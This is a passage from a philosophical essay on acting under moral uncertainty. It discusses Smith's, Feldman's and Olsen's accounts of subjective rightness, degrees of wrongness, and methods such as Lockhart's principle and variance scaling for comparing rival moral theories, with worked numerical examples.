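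The trouble arises even without the odd assumption that the paper's conclusion affects which choice you face. Gustafsson constructs a longer case in which a separate chance event settles the stakes. At the same credences, the plan that follows the rule has an expectation of 5.3 on each theory, while an available alternative has 6.

You could avoid the loss by adopting the safe plan at the start and sticking to it whatever you learn from the paper. Gustafsson objects that you would then be ignoring moral evidence you had just received. He also sees no reason why your plans at one particular moment should bind you later.

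This is a stronger objection than the one about stakes, because defenders of the favourite-theory rule can't answer it by rejecting intertheoretic comparisons. The calculation compares 3.4 with 4 within each theory separately and never compares one theory with the other. Gustafsson argues that the same problem affects other rules that avoid such comparisons.

He concludes that maximising expected moral value may still be the best approach, even if the exchange rates between theories are arbitrary. An agent who keeps the same rates throughout never follows a plan that is worse on every theory. The remaining possibility he mentions is that uncertainty between moral theories is itself irrational, though he admits that this is not much help to someone who is uncertain.

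### Smith's hierarchy of principles

Smith and Feldman also make subjective rightness depend on a theory of objective rightness, but neither requires every agent to calculate an expectation.

Because agents know different amounts, Smith attaches several principles of subjective rightness to each principle of objective rightness and ranks them in a rough hierarchy. For a utilitarian, the top principle might be to maximise utility. A utilitarian who doesn't know which act would do that can drop to maximising expected utility, and one who has no probabilities can drop further, perhaps to choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The subjectively right act is the one that the highest usable principle prescribes. Roughly, an agent can use a principle if she can derive from it an instruction that she knows how to carry out.

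This has an advantage over the disjunctive rule in the case of Harry, the doctor who has no idea how likely his three treatments are to succeed or to injure his patient. He can't maximise any expectation, but he can choose the treatment with the least bad worst outcome, which is that the patient loses the use of a foot.

Smith's approach also suits theories whose principles an act either satisfies or violates. For the principle that it is wrong to kill an innocent person, Smith suggests, as an example, a lower principle on which it is wrong to do anything you believe has more than a 0.001 probability of killing an innocent person. A man who thinks pulling a trigger has a 0.25 probability of killing an innocent person acts subjectively wrongly by this lower principle if he pulls it, even if he believes he is acting rightly. Smith doesn't endorse the figure, but a principle of this kind would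 forbid the Kantian editor to print the first story.

Olsen finds it mysterious what makes a lower principle "appropriate" to a theory. To ensure that everyone has some principle to use, Smith suggests a lowest principle on which an act is right as long as the agent believes she can perform it. Olsen questions whether this principle is appropriate to utilitarianism. He also asks what makes one principle higher than another. Smith says that a standard is needed but leaves it for another occasion, and Olsen suspects that finding one will be as hard as the original problem of explaining subjective rightness.

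The first complaint seems a little unfair. Smith does mention a common answer, which is that a lower principle suits a theory because of what people would do if they tried to follow it.

The second is harder to meet. Olsen reports Feldman's suggestion that we could rank the principles by how often they select the objectively right act, though Feldman thinks the theory would then fail to guide anyone. This ranking would also give bad advice in cases like Jill's, where it would put a principle of picking the safe drug last. Like the Kantian clause, it ignores how bad the failures are.

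### Feldman's decision procedures

In a 2012 paper that Olsen discusses, Feldman gives each theory of objective rightness its own decision procedure. A utilitarian goes through the following steps:

1. Consider the acts that she thinks she can perform.
2. Consider how valuable she takes each of them to be.
3. Consider her views about the morality of taking risks in her situation.
4. Pick out the acts that seem to fit best with a policy of maximising utility where possible without exposing people to excessive risks of serious harm.

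The acts she picks out are subjectively right for her. A virtue ethicist follows a similar procedure but uses the balance of virtue over vice instead of utility, and Feldman thinks Kantians and followers of Ross can have their own versions.

Feldman's Jill is a utilitarian who thinks it would be wrong to put John at serious risk of death unless his life depended on it. So she should give him drug A. She reaches this answer without assigning a number to John's death, which avoids the trouble that Olsen's −500 caused.

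Olsen objects to the fourth step, where Feldman speaks of acts that seem most nearly "consistent" with the policy. Feldman can't mean logical consistency, because giving drug B doesn't contradict Jill's utilitarianism or her views about risk. He presumably means that drug A fits them better, and Olsen finds this notion of fit at least as obscure as subjective rightness.

Another worry is that the result depends mostly on Jill's opinion about risk. She already thinks that she shouldn't gamble with John's life, which is nearly the conclusion the procedure was supposed to reach. If she had thought the gamble acceptable, the third step would have given her no reason to avoid it, and only the fourth step's reference to excessive risk would protect John. Expected utility at least rules out the gamble whatever she thinks about gambling.

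### Agents who accept no single theory

Both accounts need a theory of objective rightness to start from. Olsen raises the case of someone who has never taken an ethics class. She has opinions about particular acts but accepts no theory. Feldman told Olsen in conversation that none of her options would then be subjectively right or wrong.

The agent who divides her credence between Ross's theory, utilitarianism and Kantianism has thought about ethics a great deal, but she doesn't accept a theory either. Feldman's account seems to put her in the same position as the woman who never took the class. Like the disjunctive rule, it would give her no guidance, which is odd after years of careful study.

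Smith's account gives our divided agent more guidance. Olsen presents it as relative to the agent's own theory, but Smith's definition covers what is subjectively right relative to any principle of objective rightness, whether or not the agent accepts it. The agent should keep the promise that would produce 1,000 units of good relative to Ross's theory, but break it relative to utilitarianism. Smith also defines an "absolute" sense of subjective rightness, which is relative to whichever principle of objective rightness is correct. That would settle what the agent should do, but she doesn't know which principle is correct.

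The agent also cannot add her doubts about the theories to the other beliefs that Smith's principles use. Smith limits those to non-normative beliefs, such as a belief about how likely a gun is to kill someone. The agent's 0.40 credence in Ross's theory is a belief about morality, so the calculation cannot include it.

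## Replacing the clauses with degrees of wrongness

Olsen includes doubts about moral theories in the calculation through a rule that mentions no theory. The rule measures only how wrong an act might be, instead of using a separate quantity for each theory.

An act that is not wrong has a degree of wrongness of 0, and the number rises as acts become more wrong. Saving someone's life might score 0, killing one person 100, and killing two people 200. If an act is wrong to degree w₁ with probability p₁, to degree w₂ with probability p₂, and so on, its expected wrongness is p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ. According to the least-expected-wrongness rule, which Olsen labels SR-MEOW, an act is subjectively right if and only if no alternative has lower expected wrongness.

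Jill, the doctor with three drugs, knows that giving John drug A is objectively wrong, but only mildly, and Olsen scores it at 10. Giving either of the others is not wrong at all if it cures John, and wrong to degree 100 if it kills him:

Drug A: 1 × 10 = 10

Drug B: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 100) = 50

Drug C: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 100) = 50

Jill should therefore give drug A. The exact degree of wrongness of giving A doesn't matter much. A would still be the best choice if giving it were wrong to degree 15, or if Jill's evidence made it 80 per cent likely to be wrong to degree 10 and 20 per cent likely to be wrong to degree 20 (an expected wrongness of 12).

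The odds matter more. With these scores, B would be a better choice than A if B's chance of killing John were below one in ten. A score of 100 is therefore much too mild for a death, as was the earlier −500.

### Why one sentence is enough

The rule needs no list of clauses because "wrongness" covers whatever makes acts wrong. The agent finds the probability that an act is wrong to degree 100 by adding up the probabilities of every combination of facts and moral theory on which it would be that wrong. Evidence about drugs and evidence about Kant's moral theory both affect this total. If nearly all of someone's evidence favours Kantianism, then what Kantianism forbids will have a high expected wrongness for her.

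The agent in the earlier example has evidence that makes Ross's theory 0.40 probable, utilitarianism 0.35 and Kantianism 0.25. She can produce 1,000 units of good by keeping a promise or 1,001 by breaking it. Suppose that breaking it is wrong to degree 100 on both Ross's theory and Kantianism, and that keeping it is wrong to degree 1 on utilitarianism. Then breaking the promise has an expected wrongness of 0.65 × 100 = 65, and keeping it has an expected wrongness of 0.35 × 1 = 0.35. She should keep it, however probable a theory must be before she is justified in believing it. The calculation does assume that degrees of wrongness can be compared across theories, which needs a separate defence.

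The rule can also apply to the woman who has never taken an ethics class. She accepts no theory, but she may have good reason to think cruelty is worse than lateness, and the rule can use that judgment.

Olsen's rule can be stated without completing a list of moral theories. An agent who is unsure between theories still has to work out how wrong her act would be on each, but the list is now part of her evidence rather than part of the rule. The rule also gives the same explanation of why Jill's and the Kantian's acts are subjectively right, and it needs no further notion like the ones Olsen found obscure in Smith's and Feldman's accounts.

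### Whether wrongness comes in degrees

Olsen takes it to be part of commonsense morality that some wrong acts are more wrong than others. If your options are to save one person, kill one or kill two, killing one is wrong and killing two is more wrong. He finds it much less clear that one act can be more obligatory than another, because it is hard to see how more than one of your options could be obligatory.

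Some Stoics disagreed and held that all moral mistakes are equal. In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Hurka (2019) considers a modern argument for the same conclusion: an act is either permissible or not, so it can't be more or less wrong. He is willing to concede that "wrong" doesn't come in degrees, but says acts can still be more or less seriously wrong. He compares this to height. You are either over six feet tall or you aren't, but someone who is six feet ten is over six feet by much more than someone who is six feet one.

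Hurka also suggests testing which of two acts is more seriously wrong by asking which calls for more guilt, and which makes the agent more blameworthy or more deserving of punishment. Murder is more seriously wrong than breaking a promise to have lunch by all of these tests. The tests are imperfect because murderers also tend to have worse motives, which can add to the blame without making the act itself more wrong.

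If the Stoics were right that all wrong acts are equally wrong, Olsen's rule would fail. It would amount to choosing the act most likely to be objectively right, which would require Jill to gamble with John's life.

According to Hurka, part of Kant's theory also leaves no room for degrees of wrongness. A maxim either passes the test or fails it, so an insincere promise to have lunch seems as seriously wrong as murder. He counts this heavily against such theories. It also means the Kantian newspaper editor can't use the new rule until she has used some other standard to grade how serious her possible wrongs are.

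Degrees of rightness are less suited to a rule for choosing than degrees of wrongness, because the right acts in a single choice may not differ in degree. Hurka reports Peter Graham's argument that a choice often includes several wrong acts, some further from being right than others, but only one right act, and that when there are several right acts, they have equal support. Hurka accepts this for the acts available on a single occasion, although he thinks that saving ten lives on one occasion can be more importantly right than keeping a minor promise on another. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, goes further and argues that rightness and wrongness both vary on a continuous scale.

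Hurka also credits Graham with the idea of minimising expected serious wrongness. Graham used it to describe how a conscientious person might choose under risk, whereas Olsen uses it to say what subjective rightness is.

### When the rule agrees with maximising expected rightness

The simplest way to measure an act's wrongness is by how far it falls short of the best act available. Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, describes three acts whose consequences have values of 100, 99 and 0. The third seems more wrong than the second because it falls short by 100 rather than 1.

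If wrongness is this shortfall, and all the scores lie on one common scale, then minimising expected wrongness and maximising expected rightness always recommend the same acts. To see why, let r₁ be an act's degree of rightness in the first possible case, and m₁ the degree of rightness of the best act available in that case. The act's wrongness in that case is m₁ − r₁. Its expected wrongness is therefore:

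p₁(m₁ − r₁) + … + pₙ(mₙ − rₙ)

= (p₁m₁ + … + pₙmₙ) − (p₁r₁ + … + pₙrₙ)

The first bracket depends only on the best score in each case, so it is the same for every act. The second bracket is the act's expected rightness. So expected wrongness equals a constant minus expected rightness, and the two rules rank the acts in the same order. The proof assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect how probable the cases are.

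With the scores Olsen used for the expected-Ross rule, the best available score is always 100, so drug A (90) falls short by 10 and the fatal drug (−500) by 600. The expected wrongness of A is therefore 10, and that of B is 300, which is 100 − (−200). Olsen's new score for A is also 10, but his new score for the fatal drug is 100, not 600. B therefore becomes acceptable at a one-in-ten risk of death instead of one in sixty.

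The proof also covers doubts about theories. According to the cook's first theory, the stew falls short of the crab by 2. According to the second, the crab falls short of the stew by 20. Then:

Crab: (0.51 × 0) + (0.49 × 20) = 9.8

Stew: (0.51 × 2) + (0.49 × 0) = 1.02

The expected rightness of the two dinners was −9.29 and −0.51, and subtracting these from the constant, 0.51, gives the same two figures.

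If wrongness is the shortfall, Olsen's rule is a more concise statement of a familiar rule. It can lead to different choices only if it uses a different measure of wrongness.

### Wrongness that grows faster than the shortfall

Large failures might be wrong out of proportion to their size. Suppose one act is certain to fall short of the best by 10, while another has a 0.1 chance of falling short by 60 and is otherwise the best. If wrongness equals the shortfall, the first act has an expected wrongness of 10 and the second 6, so the agent should take the gamble. If wrongness is the square of the shortfall, the figures are 100 and 0.1 × 3,600 = 360, so she should choose the certain, smaller failure. If she maximised expected rightness, she would still gamble.

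Squaring need not be correct, since any measure of wrongness that grows quickly enough with the shortfall will reverse the verdict. The result also closely resembles caution about moral risk. A person who thinks large failures are disproportionately wrong can make exactly the same choices as one who thinks wrongness equals the shortfall but is unwilling to gamble with it. The second person's choices can satisfy the least-expected-wrongness rule only if we attribute to her the first person's opinions about wrongness.

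There are other reasons to separate wrongness from the shortfall. Gustafsson defends a form of consequentialism on which wrongness also depends on how difficult it would have been to do better. Hurka asks whether good deeds always reduce the seriousness of a wrong. He contrasts two answers:

- On the gap view, the seriousness of a wrong is the strength of the duty you violate minus the strength of the duty you fulfil.
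- On the absolute-strength view, only the duty you violate counts.

Suppose one act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. The first act is more seriously wrong on the absolute-strength view (10 against 6) but less seriously wrong on the gap view (4 against 5).

Hurka thinks the gap view is right about duties to do good. Suppose you ought to save ten people from drowning but save only six, because you don't want to miss the start of a television programme. This is wrong, but surely less wrong than saving nobody. Hurka is less sure about duties such as the duty not to kill. If a doctor kills an innocent person and uses his organs to save five patients, the five lives don't seem to reduce the wrong by much. But they seem to reduce it somewhat, since killing one person to save two would be worse.

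He therefore proposes a mixed view for such duties. Suppose you may kill an innocent person only if this saves at least twenty lives. Killing one person to save five is then as wrong as failing to save twenty people on the absolute-strength view, and fifteen on the gap view. If the two views get equal weight, the killing is as wrong as failing to save seventeen and a half.

On this mixed view, wrongness can jump at the threshold. Killing one person to save nineteen misses the threshold by one life, but it is as wrong as failing to save ten and a half, halfway between twenty and one. Suppose a killing will save either nineteen people or twenty-one, with equal probability, and you ought to kill if it would save twenty-one. If we measure wrongness by the shortfall, killing and refusing each have an expected wrongness of 0.5, so you may do either. On the mixed view, the expected wrongness of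 refusing is still 0.5, but that of killing is 5.25, so you should refuse.

Hurka points out that the mixed view has a similar effect when you are undecided between consequentialism and a theory that forbids the killing. The lives you save reduce the wrongness of killing only partly, but the life you spare by refusing to kill counts in full against the wrongness of letting the others die. He finds the result attractive but admits he has no decisive argument against applying the gap view to every duty.

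### Theories that permit less than the best

The two rules also differ when a theory doesn't treat every shortfall as wrong. Olsen describes a burning house with two children inside. You can do nothing, lose one arm saving one child, or lose both arms saving both. He thinks all three are permissible, and he revises Ross's theory to allow them.

The revised theory ranks acts twice, first by moral duties alone and then by moral and prudential duties together. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher both times. If each child counts for 100 and each arm for 500, doing nothing scores −200 morally and 800 overall, saving one child scores 0 and 0, and saving both scores 200 and −800. No option beats another in both rankings, so none is wrong. The least-expected-wrongness rule would permit all three, whereas maximising expected moral rightness would require you to lose both arms to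 save both children.

Doing less than the best can be permissible for reasons other than personal sacrifice. In *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, Lazar and Graham (2019) discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless you turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Deontologists think that bringing about the best outcome is sometimes wrong and sometimes optional. Many of them think you may turn the trolley, and Lazar and Graham suspect that most of these would deny that you have to. If turning it is optional, letting it run isn't wrong at all, even though four more people die than in the best outcome.

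Norcross (2006) argues that consequentialists should evaluate acts only in terms that come in degrees. On such a theory, there is no line between permissible and wrong acts, so this difference between the two rules disappears. But Olsen wants a rule that also suits people with good reason to accept theories that have one.

### Rescues and negative wrongness

Risk makes the difference more important. In another of Olsen's cases, only one child is in the burning house, hiding under a bed. You can do nothing, go in and save the child, or go in and save the bed. Going in will leave you permanently disabled. You are justified in believing that doing nothing and saving the child are both permissible, and that saving the bed is wrong to degree 20, because it requires no less sacrifice than saving the child. Saving the bed has an expected wrongness of 20 and the other two options 0, so the rule forbids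 only saving the bed, which seems right.

Olsen then changes the options. You can do nothing or go in, but you don't know whether you will end up saving the child or the bed, and your evidence makes the two equally likely:

Do nothing: 1 × 0 = 0

Go in: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 20) = 10

The rule now forbids you to go in. This case is slightly odd because you seem to be predicting your own choice instead of making it, but the problem is more general. If doing nothing is certainly permissible, any heroic act with the slightest chance of being wrong has a higher expected wrongness, so the rule forbids it.

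Olsen isn't sure this is a problem, since one might ask why you should risk acting wrongly when you could do something certainly right. But Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, lists Olsen's 2018 article among works that fail to accommodate supererogation, or doing good beyond what duty requires.

Olsen's dissertation offers a two-part amendment for readers who share this worry. First, supererogatory acts get negative degrees of wrongness, and the further an act goes beyond duty, the lower its score. Second, an act is subjectively right if it minimises expected wrongness or if its expected wrongness is 0 or less. If saving the child scores −50, going in has an expected wrongness of (0.5 × −50) + (0.5 × 20) = −15. Doing nothing still scores 0, so you may do either. Without the second part of the amendment, the rule would require you to go in.

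The amendment gives the right answer here, but it lets possible heroism offset a possible grave wrong. Suppose a fuel lorry is burning outside a family's house. A passer-by is permitted to run away. He could instead drive the lorry away at great risk to his life, but he doesn't know where the road leads. There is an even chance that it leads to an empty quay, which would make him a hero, and an even chance that it leads to a crowded market, where the explosion would kill several people. If reaching the quay scores −50 and reaching the market scores +49, driving has an expected score of −0.5, so the amended rule permits it. But it seems clearly wrong to take an even chance of killing several people when he could permissibly run away.

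Olsen could reply that killing several people should score far more than 49. That would settle this case, but nothing in the amendment prevents a sufficiently heroic alternative from outweighing any finite score for a wrong. The amendment also leaves open how to weigh heroism against wrongness. If greater danger to the agent makes an act more heroic, then increasing the danger to the driver would entitle him to impose a greater risk on the market, which is absurd.

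The amendment also gives up a verdict that the original rule got right. Suppose the burning house has two staircases, and both would cost you the same injuries. There is a 60 per cent chance that both lead to the child, a 30 per cent chance that only the main stairs do, and a 10 per cent chance that neither does. Score a rescue at −50. Choosing the wrong stairs when the others would have worked is wrong to degree 20, like saving the bed, and failing when neither would have worked scores 0:

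Main stairs: 0.9 × −50 = −45

Back stairs: (0.6 × −50) + (0.3 × 20) = −24

Both expectations are below 0, so the amended rule permits taking the back stairs, even though they give the child a worse chance and are no better for you. Without negative scores, the main stairs have an expected wrongness of 0 and the back stairs 6, so the original rule forbids the back stairs.

Lazar (2019), in *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, diagnoses the problem differently. He distinguishes two kinds of rule. One discounts verdicts about objective permissibility by their probability, and the other discounts the reasons behind those verdicts in the same way. Minimising expected wrongness is a rule of the first kind, and he concludes that the second kind suits deontologists better. This is plausible in the fire cases, because minimising expected wrongness starts from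 the verdict that doing nothing is permissible and doesn't weigh the opposing considerations behind it, the child's life and your injuries.

Lazar and Graham describe a rule of the second kind. It permits an act if no alternative has more expected moral reason behind it. It also permits an act if each better alternative either would require an unreasonably greater sacrifice from the agent or is better only because it benefits the agent. In the second fire case, this rule lets you go in or, because of the injuries, stay out. It forbids the back stairs, since the main stairs are better and require no greater sacrifice. It also forbids driving the lorry, as long as the danger to the people in the market outweighs the hope of saving the family. Lazar and Graham think even this rule needs changing, because you may be free to let the trolley run even though pulling the lever would require no sacrifice.

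### Imprecise evidence

Olsen's formula needs an exact probability for every degree of wrongness an act might have, such as the probability that your next act is wrong to degree 14.5938547. Olsen is inclined to think that your evidence may well justify an exact probability that you can't discover. But he recognises that many philosophers will say there is no exact probability, and he adapts his rule to allow for that view.

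In the adapted version, a set of probability functions represents the agent's evidence. Each function gives an exact probability to every proposition. Olsen compares the set to a congress of politicians, each with a precise opinion about everything. An act is subjectively right if it minimises expected wrongness on every function in the set, and wrong if it does so on none. If it does so on only some, it is indeterminate whether the act is right or wrong. An act is obligatory if it is the only act that minimises expected wrongness on every function.

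Imprecision often does no harm when one possible wrong is much worse than the other. Even if the cook's evidence put the probability of her second theory anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent, serving the stew would have the lower expected wrongness. At 10 per cent, the probability in that range most favourable to serving the crab, the expected wrongness is 1.8 for the stew and 2 for the crab.

Suppose instead that Jill has some evidence that drug B is the cure, and her evidence puts its chance of being fatal anywhere between 5 and 30 per cent. With Olsen's scores, A always has an expected wrongness of 10, while B's ranges from 5 to 30 and C's from 70 to 95. C is never best, so giving it is wrong. B is best if its chance of killing John is below 10 per cent, and A is best if it is above that, so neither act is determinately right or determinately wrong.

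Jill still has to give John something. She can rule out C, but the adapted rule gives her no reason to prefer the safe drug to the one that may have a 30 per cent chance of killing him. She might compare the worst expectation each drug could have, 10 for A and 30 for B, and choose A. Or she might take indeterminacy as permission to give either. Olsen's rule includes neither policy, and he doesn't intend it as a decision procedure.

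Harry, the doctor with no probabilities for his three treatments, is in a worse position. If his evidence is consistent with every assignment of probabilities to the cures and injuries, each treatment is best under some assignments and worse than another treatment under others. All three are therefore indeterminate, and he can't rule out even one.

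## Putting rival theories on one scale

Harry can't calculate an expectation because he has no probabilities. Someone who is unsure between moral theories can have all the probabilities she needs and still be unable to calculate one, because the theories' scores for her options may be in different units.

As an illustration, suppose a landowner has a marshy field next to a village. He can cover it with houses, build on a strip and leave the rest wild, or leave all of it to wildlife. He has a credence of 0.6 in theory 1, on which only people matter, and 0.4 in theory 2, on which animals matter as well. The scores are invented:

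| Act | Theory 1 (0.6) | Theory 2 (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| a. Houses | 10 | 0 |
| b. Strip | 8 | 60 |
| c. Reserve | 0 | 100 |

Under the favourite-theory rule, he should build the houses. If he takes the expectation of the scores as they stand, he gets 6 for the houses, 28.8 for the strip and 40 for the reserve, so he should leave the field alone.

That calculation treats a point on theory 2 as worth exactly one point on theory 1. Suppose instead that it is worth k points on theory 1. Then:

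Houses: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0k) = 6

Strip: (0.6 × 8) + (0.4 × 60k) = 4.8 + 24k

Reserve: (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100k) = 40k

The houses are best if k is below 0.05, the strip if k is between 0.05 and 0.3, and the reserve if k is above 0.3. So the landowner only needs to know which range the exchange rate falls in, not its exact value.

### What a theory's own ranking leaves open

The theories themselves may not determine k. *Moral Uncertainty* explains that a moral theory may consist only of claims that one act is at least as choiceworthy as another. Such a theory's verdicts about gambles can settle only the relative sizes of the gaps between acts, as they could for Ross's duties.

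On theory 1, for example, the gap between the strip and the reserve is four times the gap between the houses and the strip. Someone who accepts theory 1 should therefore be indifferent between the strip and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the houses and a 20 per cent chance of the reserve. Multiplying all of theory 1's scores by 1,000 would not change her indifference, but it would make the landowner build the houses, because it has the same effect as dividing k by 1,000. So he could know every verdict of both theories, including their verdicts on gambles, and still not know k.

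Comparing theories in whatever units seem natural for each can go wrong. Hedden gives an example in *Does MITE Make Right?*. Someone is certain that happiness is all that matters, but she doesn't know whether to maximise the total or the average. She can increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness from x to half of x. This is a gain of 6 billion times x in total happiness and a loss of half of x in average happiness. If she puts these numbers straight into the formula, she should go ahead unless she is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident that the average is what counts.

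We could prevent this by multiplying the average by some large number. But that number determines how big a population increase must be to outweigh a given fall in the average, and neither theory provides a basis for choosing it.

Economists face a similar problem when they compare one person's welfare with another's. Hedden thinks they have a firmer basis for comparison, because people share a biology. If two patients undergo the same painful operation, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, it's reasonable to suppose that they suffer about equally. It is hard to think of anything similar that would let us compare two moral theories.

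### Equalising what is at stake

Lockhart proposed the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which assigns the same maximum degree of rightness to each theory's best available act and the same minimum degree to each theory's worst. If a theory ranks all the available acts equally, they all count as maximally right on that theory.

For the landowner, we can set the best act on each theory to 1 and the worst to 0. The strip then scores 0.8 on theory 1 and 0.6 on theory 2:

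Houses: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.60

Strip: (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.72

Reserve: (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.40

He should build on the strip. Theory 1's scores range over 10 points and theory 2's over 100, so k is 0.1 under Lockhart's principle.

The best argument for Lockhart's principle is that it uses only information contained in the theories and prevents any theory from deciding the choice just because someone wrote its scores in large numbers. *Moral Uncertainty* notes that Lockhart might be describing how theories really compare or advising us what to do when they can't be compared. The second reading is easier to accept, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if every theory had the same amount at stake in every choice.

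The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that the principle is arbitrary in equalising the gap between the best and worst acts rather than some other feature of the scores. Hedden adds that it is arbitrary to rule out the possibility that more is at stake on one theory than on another.

The crab dinner illustrates this second complaint. The cook has two options, and her two theories rank them in opposite orders. After scaling, the better dinner on each theory gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the crab has an expected score of 0.51 and the stew 0.49. Under Lockhart's principle, she should therefore boil the crabs. Whenever two theories rank two acts in opposite orders, the principle gives the same answer as the favourite-theory rule. But that rule ignores the stakes, which was one of the main reasons for taking expectations instead.

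Now suppose somebody points out a fourth option, which is to flood the village and turn it into a lake. Call this act d. It scores −90 on theory 1 and 50 on theory 2. Nobody would choose it, because the strip and the reserve are both better on both theories. But the scores on theory 1 now range from −90 to 10, so we have to scale them again:

Houses: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.60

Strip: (0.6 × 0.98) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.828

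Reserve: (0.6 × 0.90) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.94

Lake: (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.20

Both ranges are now 100 points, so k has risen from 0.1 to 1 and the landowner should choose the reserve. A neighbour who wanted the field kept wild could bring about this choice just by suggesting flooding the village as another option.

Before scaling, we could delete acts like the lake, which are worse than some other act on every theory, but this wouldn't help much. If the lake scored 101 on theory 2 instead of 50, no other act would be better on both theories, so it wouldn't be deleted. The reserve would still win, with 0.936 against 0.826 for the strip. The lake would still be a very poor choice, since it would be better than the reserve only if k were above 135.

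The options that happen to be available are poor evidence of what a point on one theory is worth on another. Nothing about people or animals changed when somebody mentioned the lake. An agent whose exchange rates between theories change with the options also loses the protection that Gustafsson claimed for expected moral value, which depended on keeping the same rates throughout.

### Equalising the variance

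MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept Lockhart's aim of giving every theory an equal say, but deny that his principle achieves it. Their alternative, which MacAskill and Ord developed with Owen Cotton-Barratt, gives every theory's scores the same variance.

A variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. On theory 1, the mean is 6, so the distances are 4, 2 and −6, and the variance is (16 + 4 + 36) ÷ 3 = 18.67. On theory 2, the mean is 53.3 and the variance is 1,688.9. To make the variances equal, we divide each score by its theory's standard deviation, the square root of the variance. This is 4.32 for theory 1 and 41.10 for theory 2:

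Houses: (0.6 × 10 ÷ 4.32) + (0.4 × 0 ÷ 41.10) = 1.39

Strip: (0.6 × 8 ÷ 4.32) + (0.4 × 60 ÷ 41.10) = 1.69

Reserve: (0.6 × 0 ÷ 4.32) + (0.4 × 100 ÷ 41.10) = 0.97

The strip wins again. Here k is 4.32 ÷ 41.10, or about 0.105, which is close to Lockhart's 0.1.

The two methods give different results when theories spread their scores differently. Suppose there are ten acts. One theory scores five of them 1 and the other five 0. Another scores one act 1, one act 0, and the remaining eight 0.5. Both ranges are 1, so Lockhart would leave the scores unchanged. But the first theory puts a full point between every act in one half and every act in the other, whereas the second scores most pairs of acts equally. The first therefore has much more influence on the result. Its variance is 0.25, compared with 0.05 for the second.

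Variance is a natural measure of this influence because it is half the average squared difference between two acts drawn at random (with replacement). *Moral Uncertainty* defends the stronger claim that only equalising the variance gives theories an "equal say", on either of two precise definitions of that phrase. If theories should have an equal say, this gives variance scaling a good answer to Sepielli's charge of arbitrariness.

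Variance scaling doesn't solve the problem with the lake, though. Adding the lake changes the standard deviations to 41.74 and 35.62, so k rises to about 1.17 and the landowner should choose the reserve. It doesn't solve the cook's problem either, because with two acts, each theory's standard deviation is half the gap between its scores, so variance scaling gives the same verdict as Lockhart's principle.

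*Moral Uncertainty* also considers scaling over all possible choices instead of the choice at hand. This keeps the rates fixed, so mentioning the lake makes no difference, and it lets one theory have more at stake than another in a particular choice. But we then need a way to count possible acts. If the landowner lists a fenced reserve and an unfenced one as two acts with the same scores, the range of each theory's scores stays the same, but k rises from 0.105 to 0.111 under variance scaling. The change is small for one duplicate, but over all possible acts the result could depend heavily on how finely we divide them, and it isn't clear what would make one division correct.

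### Finding a unit that the theories share

Another approach looks at what the theories are about. In MacAskill's (2014) *Normative Uncertainty*, a doctor called Susan has one vial of a drug, which she can give to a human patient, give to two chimpanzees, or divide among all three. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as human welfare. Curing the human is worth 100. If she divides the drug, he gets a benefit worth 99, and each chimpanzee gets half a cure, worth either 0 or 50:

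Human only: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 100) = 100

Divide: (0.5 × 99) + (0.5 × 199) = 149

Chimpanzees only: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 200) = 100

Susan should divide the drug. MacAskill's table gives treating only the human a score of 0 if chimpanzees matter, which seems to be a slip, but dividing the drug comes out best even if the score is corrected. The comparison is easy because the human's cure is worth the same whether or not chimpanzees matter, so Susan can use it as her unit.

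Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, generalises this idea, arguing that the content of moral theories, including the deeper claims that explain their verdicts, should determine how we compare them. If two theories value pleasure in the same way and only one also values beauty, we can scale them so that pleasure has the same value in both. This seems much better than equalising their ranges, since it gives a morally relevant reason for the rate.

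We could treat the landowner's theories in the same way. Suppose theory 2 is theory 1 with animals added. Then the houses score 0 on theory 2 because they are worth 10 to people and −10 to animals. The strip is worth 8 to people and 52 to animals, and the reserve is worth 0 to people and 100 to animals. A point is worth the same on both theories, so k is 1 and he should choose the reserve. The lake also fits this account, at −90 for people and 140 for animals, and adding it doesn't affect the rate.

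Theory 2 might instead give people a tenth of the importance they have on theory 1, with animals' interests mattering on this reduced scale. The balance between people and animals within theory 2 would be the same either way, but k would be 0.1, so the landowner should build on the strip. The theories agree about the relative importance of benefits to people, and we have to decide whether they also agree about the absolute importance of those benefits.

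*Moral Uncertainty* raises the same difficulty about utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Does prioritarianism add concern for the worse off, or subtract concern for the better off? We could try to settle this with cases where the two theories agree. Both imply that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one of them, so perhaps we should give saving one person the same value on each theory. Sepielli once made a similar proposal.

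Suppose Annie is 16 and a drug would give her nine more years. If prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length, the drug is worth √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism. Equating these values makes one prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units. If Annie is 64 instead, the drug is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism and still 9 on utilitarianism, which makes one prioritarian unit worth nearly 17 utilitarian units. The two rates can't both be right. Sepielli later abandoned the proposal to compare theories through cases where they agree, because different cases can give inconsistent comparisons.

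Some theories don't agree on anything we could use to set a shared unit. If only happiness has value on one theory and only virtue on another, nothing has value on both. A shared unit is most convincing where the doubt is narrow, as it is for Susan or for someone who accepts Ross's list of duties but is unsure how much weight to give one of them.

### Working backwards from what the agent should do

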